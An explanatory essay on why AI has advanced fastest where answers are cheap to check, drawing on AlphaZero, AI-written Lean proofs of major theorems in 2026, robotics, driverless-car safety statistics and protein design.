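AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. As it played, it adjusted its neural network to predict winners better and find good moves sooner. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it played 44 million games in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours.

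A person playing one-hour games without ever sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play as many games as AlphaZero played in training. So AlphaZero reached mastery through far more trial and error than any human player, not by reasoning from the rules. It could play that many because about 1,400 games finished every second on some 5,000 specialised chips.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

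Computers can also check mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step against fixed logical rules, so anyone who trusts the kernel can accept a theorem without following the argument.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a similar project in 2024, with funding for five years. The agents were translating and filling in a known argument, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

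The next month brought a discovery. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. The solver must find a setting in which every rule has at least one switch in its named position. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Clever methods skip many of them, but the hypothesis was that the worst cases would always take at least

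2^(*cn*)

steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. If so, the work keeps doubling each time the puzzle grows by a certain number of switches.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for which the number of extra variables needed to double the work keeps growing as the problem gets larger. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery to 16 October. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean.

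Neither algorithm will speed up a calculation that anyone could run. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Branwen had warned that some supposed limits on computation rest on unproved conjectures, and this conjecture turned out to be false, but that has no practical effect on planning routes or simulating molecules.

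The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that above 2,657 the error is always smaller than

√*x* · ln *x* / 8π

which for a million is about 550. Computers had confirmed the pattern behind this rule in more than ten trillion cases, but no number of cases could rule out an exception further on.

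In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the problem "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the hypothesis with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a useful result, to 16 November. A week before the proof came out, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035.

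Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November. The next day, volunteers who had compiled and checked it announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

The six weeks understate the human contribution. By Alpöge's account, he steered the work towards the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Neither project had to wait for a physical experiment.

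### Robots and driverless cars

Machines that act in the physical world have improved more slowly. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*). That is impressive for a humanoid, but at that rate a robot handling a thousand parts in a shift would get about forty wrong.

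General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Google began its driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Seventeen years later its cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

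Rare events like these take a long time to learn from, because a car may drive very far before it meets one. Deaths are even harder to study. Americans die on the roads at a rate of very roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers covering Waymo's 270 million miles would have seen about three deaths. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as those drivers, they would still have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing none, so even a record of no deaths would barely meet the usual standard of evidence. Waymo also drives billions of simulated miles, but its engineers can only simulate situations that they have thought of or their software has generated.

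### The case for cheap checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in a 2025 essay that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He thinks the best tasks have answers that everyone agrees are right or wrong, and that a computer can judge many attempts at them quickly and with little noise. Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he fears includes building better AI.

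A model can write thousands of attempted proofs, and Lean will reject most of them. The model's trainers then make the reasoning behind the successful ones more likely next time. This is trial and error, just as self-play is. If *a* is the cost of producing an attempt, *c* the cost of checking it and *q* the chance that it succeeds, the average cost of a success is

(*a* + *c*) / *q*

If one attempt in a million works, and each takes a second to make and check, a success takes about 12 days on average. If each attempt needs a week in the laboratory, a success takes about 19,000 years, or 19 years with a thousand experiments running at once. Better reasoning raises the success rate *q*, and so does training on attempts that have already been checked. This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, which was clearly untrue of Claude's 90 failed designs for one protein.

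This evidence suggests that how easily ideas can be tested matters more than Kelly's distinction between thinking and work. A mathematician who tries an idea on paper and crosses it out is also experimenting.

Lean's ability to check parts separately matters especially for long proofs. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, the smaller results that lead up to a theorem. If Claude had written each with a 99.99 per cent chance of being right and nobody had checked any until the end, the chance that all were right would be less than one in 10³⁵. Because Lean can reject each faulty lemma separately, the errors don't accumulate. This also makes a small reward available at every step, which avoids the long delay that Barak and Edelman thought would make long tasks hard to train for.

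The checking is fast. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the fastest checker accepted almost 1.5 million definitions and results in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Human referees found a gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and he needed about a year to repair it.

Writing a proof in a form that Lean can read used to take a lot of labour. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to do this for OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow, whereas OpenAI took 17. The saving is enormous, even allowing for two weaknesses in the comparison. It sets hours of labour against elapsed hours, which overstates the saving a little because many computers can work at once. The estimate also rests on a guess that a page of research takes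 twenty times as much effort as a textbook page.

Without Lean, the Riemann proof might have persuaded nobody. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's note describing the argument made no sense to experts. One of them wrote that "it reads like it was written by an insane person" and took the proof seriously only because of the Lean code.

A Lean proof doesn't provide an explanation, though. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end, and a written version had run past 250,000 pages. Two days later, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed checks by six separate kernels. He has also written a 265-page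 guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Making the proof understandable has been slower than finding it, as one would expect if progress depends on checking, since no program can check whether a reader has understood.

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo similarly found the first version of the 3-SAT result completely unreadable, and that the outside experts to whom OpenAI had sent it wrote a clearer version before OpenAI published anything.

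People spent years making this kind of checking easy. Volunteers have been building Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, since 2017, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that each definition and lemma they add makes later proofs easier. AlphaFold likewise depended on a public archive of protein structures that biologists had been filling for decades.

### Results that fit neither explanation well

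Some problems remain hard for AI even though they need no laboratory and a computer can check their answers. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. A geometric rule turns known solutions into new ones, in this case *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. The rule can produce all of a curve's solutions from a finite starting set. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed, not counting any that lead back to themselves when the rule is repeated. This curve has rank 1.

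A computer can quickly confirm that a list of solutions is independent, so a search for elliptic curves of high rank gets the fast feedback that AI supposedly needs. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The record had risen by only one in the previous 18 years. But the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Setting new records cannot settle that question, which requires a proof, and quick checking does not help much if hardly any attempt comes close.

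Easy checking therefore reduces the effort each attempt takes but doesn't guarantee that any attempt will work. P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, was also unsolved in early December 2026, although Lean could check a solution. That is weak evidence that such problems will stay open, given how the Riemann hypothesis looked in August.

The simulated humanoid is another awkward case, because the best model failed 39 times in 100 even though the tasks need no physical robot and a program can check whether they were completed. The models tested were general-purpose, so a fairer comparison would first give a model practice in the simulator equivalent to AlphaZero's.

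AI progress also varies among fields that depend on physical experiments. AI has quickly improved recipes for making proteins outside cells and designs for proteins that bind to a target, but AI-designed drugs still fail the first real test in patients about as often as other drugs do. The difference is that a laboratory can test a thousand mixtures or binders in parallel within weeks, while a drug trial takes much longer to produce one result.

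### Evidence that would separate them

The two explanations give the same predictions for chess and drug trials, so more examples of that kind will not help choose between them. Their predictions differ for the other two boxes below.

| | Quick, cheap verdict | Slow or costly verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **No physical experiment** | Chess, formal proofs | Philosophy, forecasts decades ahead |
| **Physical experiment** | Protein binders, cell-free recipes | Drug trials, road safety |

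If the need for physical experiment is the main obstacle, AI should do well in philosophy and badly with protein binders. If the difficulty of checking answers matters more, the reverse should be true. The protein results favour the second explanation. Progress in philosophy is much harder to measure because its answers are hard to check. AI could be improving there without anyone being able to show it, so the visible record probably exaggerates the lead of mathematics.

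Mathematics is also a poor test of either explanation because the axioms already determine whatever a proof can establish. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to a number theorist whom Kakaes quotes. A failed proof shows a mathematician that her reasoning was wrong, but a failed drug trial can also show a biologist something about the body that no existing paper contained. Some biological experiments therefore both check guesses and supply new facts, and an easy way of checking guesses would not supply the facts.

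A training experiment could measure how much the checking contributes. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same mathematics with the same computing power, give only one Lean's feedback on its proofs, and test both on new problems. If the copy without feedback did nearly as well, automatic checking would explain little of AI's lead in mathematics. Researchers could also watch what happens when volunteers add a neglected branch of mathematics to Mathlib. If checking matters, AI's progress should then speed up more in that branch than in others.

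The laboratory version would still use physical experiments and vary only the delay in receiving results. Two AI systems could improve the same protein recipe with the same number of tests, one receiving results daily and the other monthly. If both needed about the same number of rounds, the monthly system would take about thirty times as long because of the delay alone.
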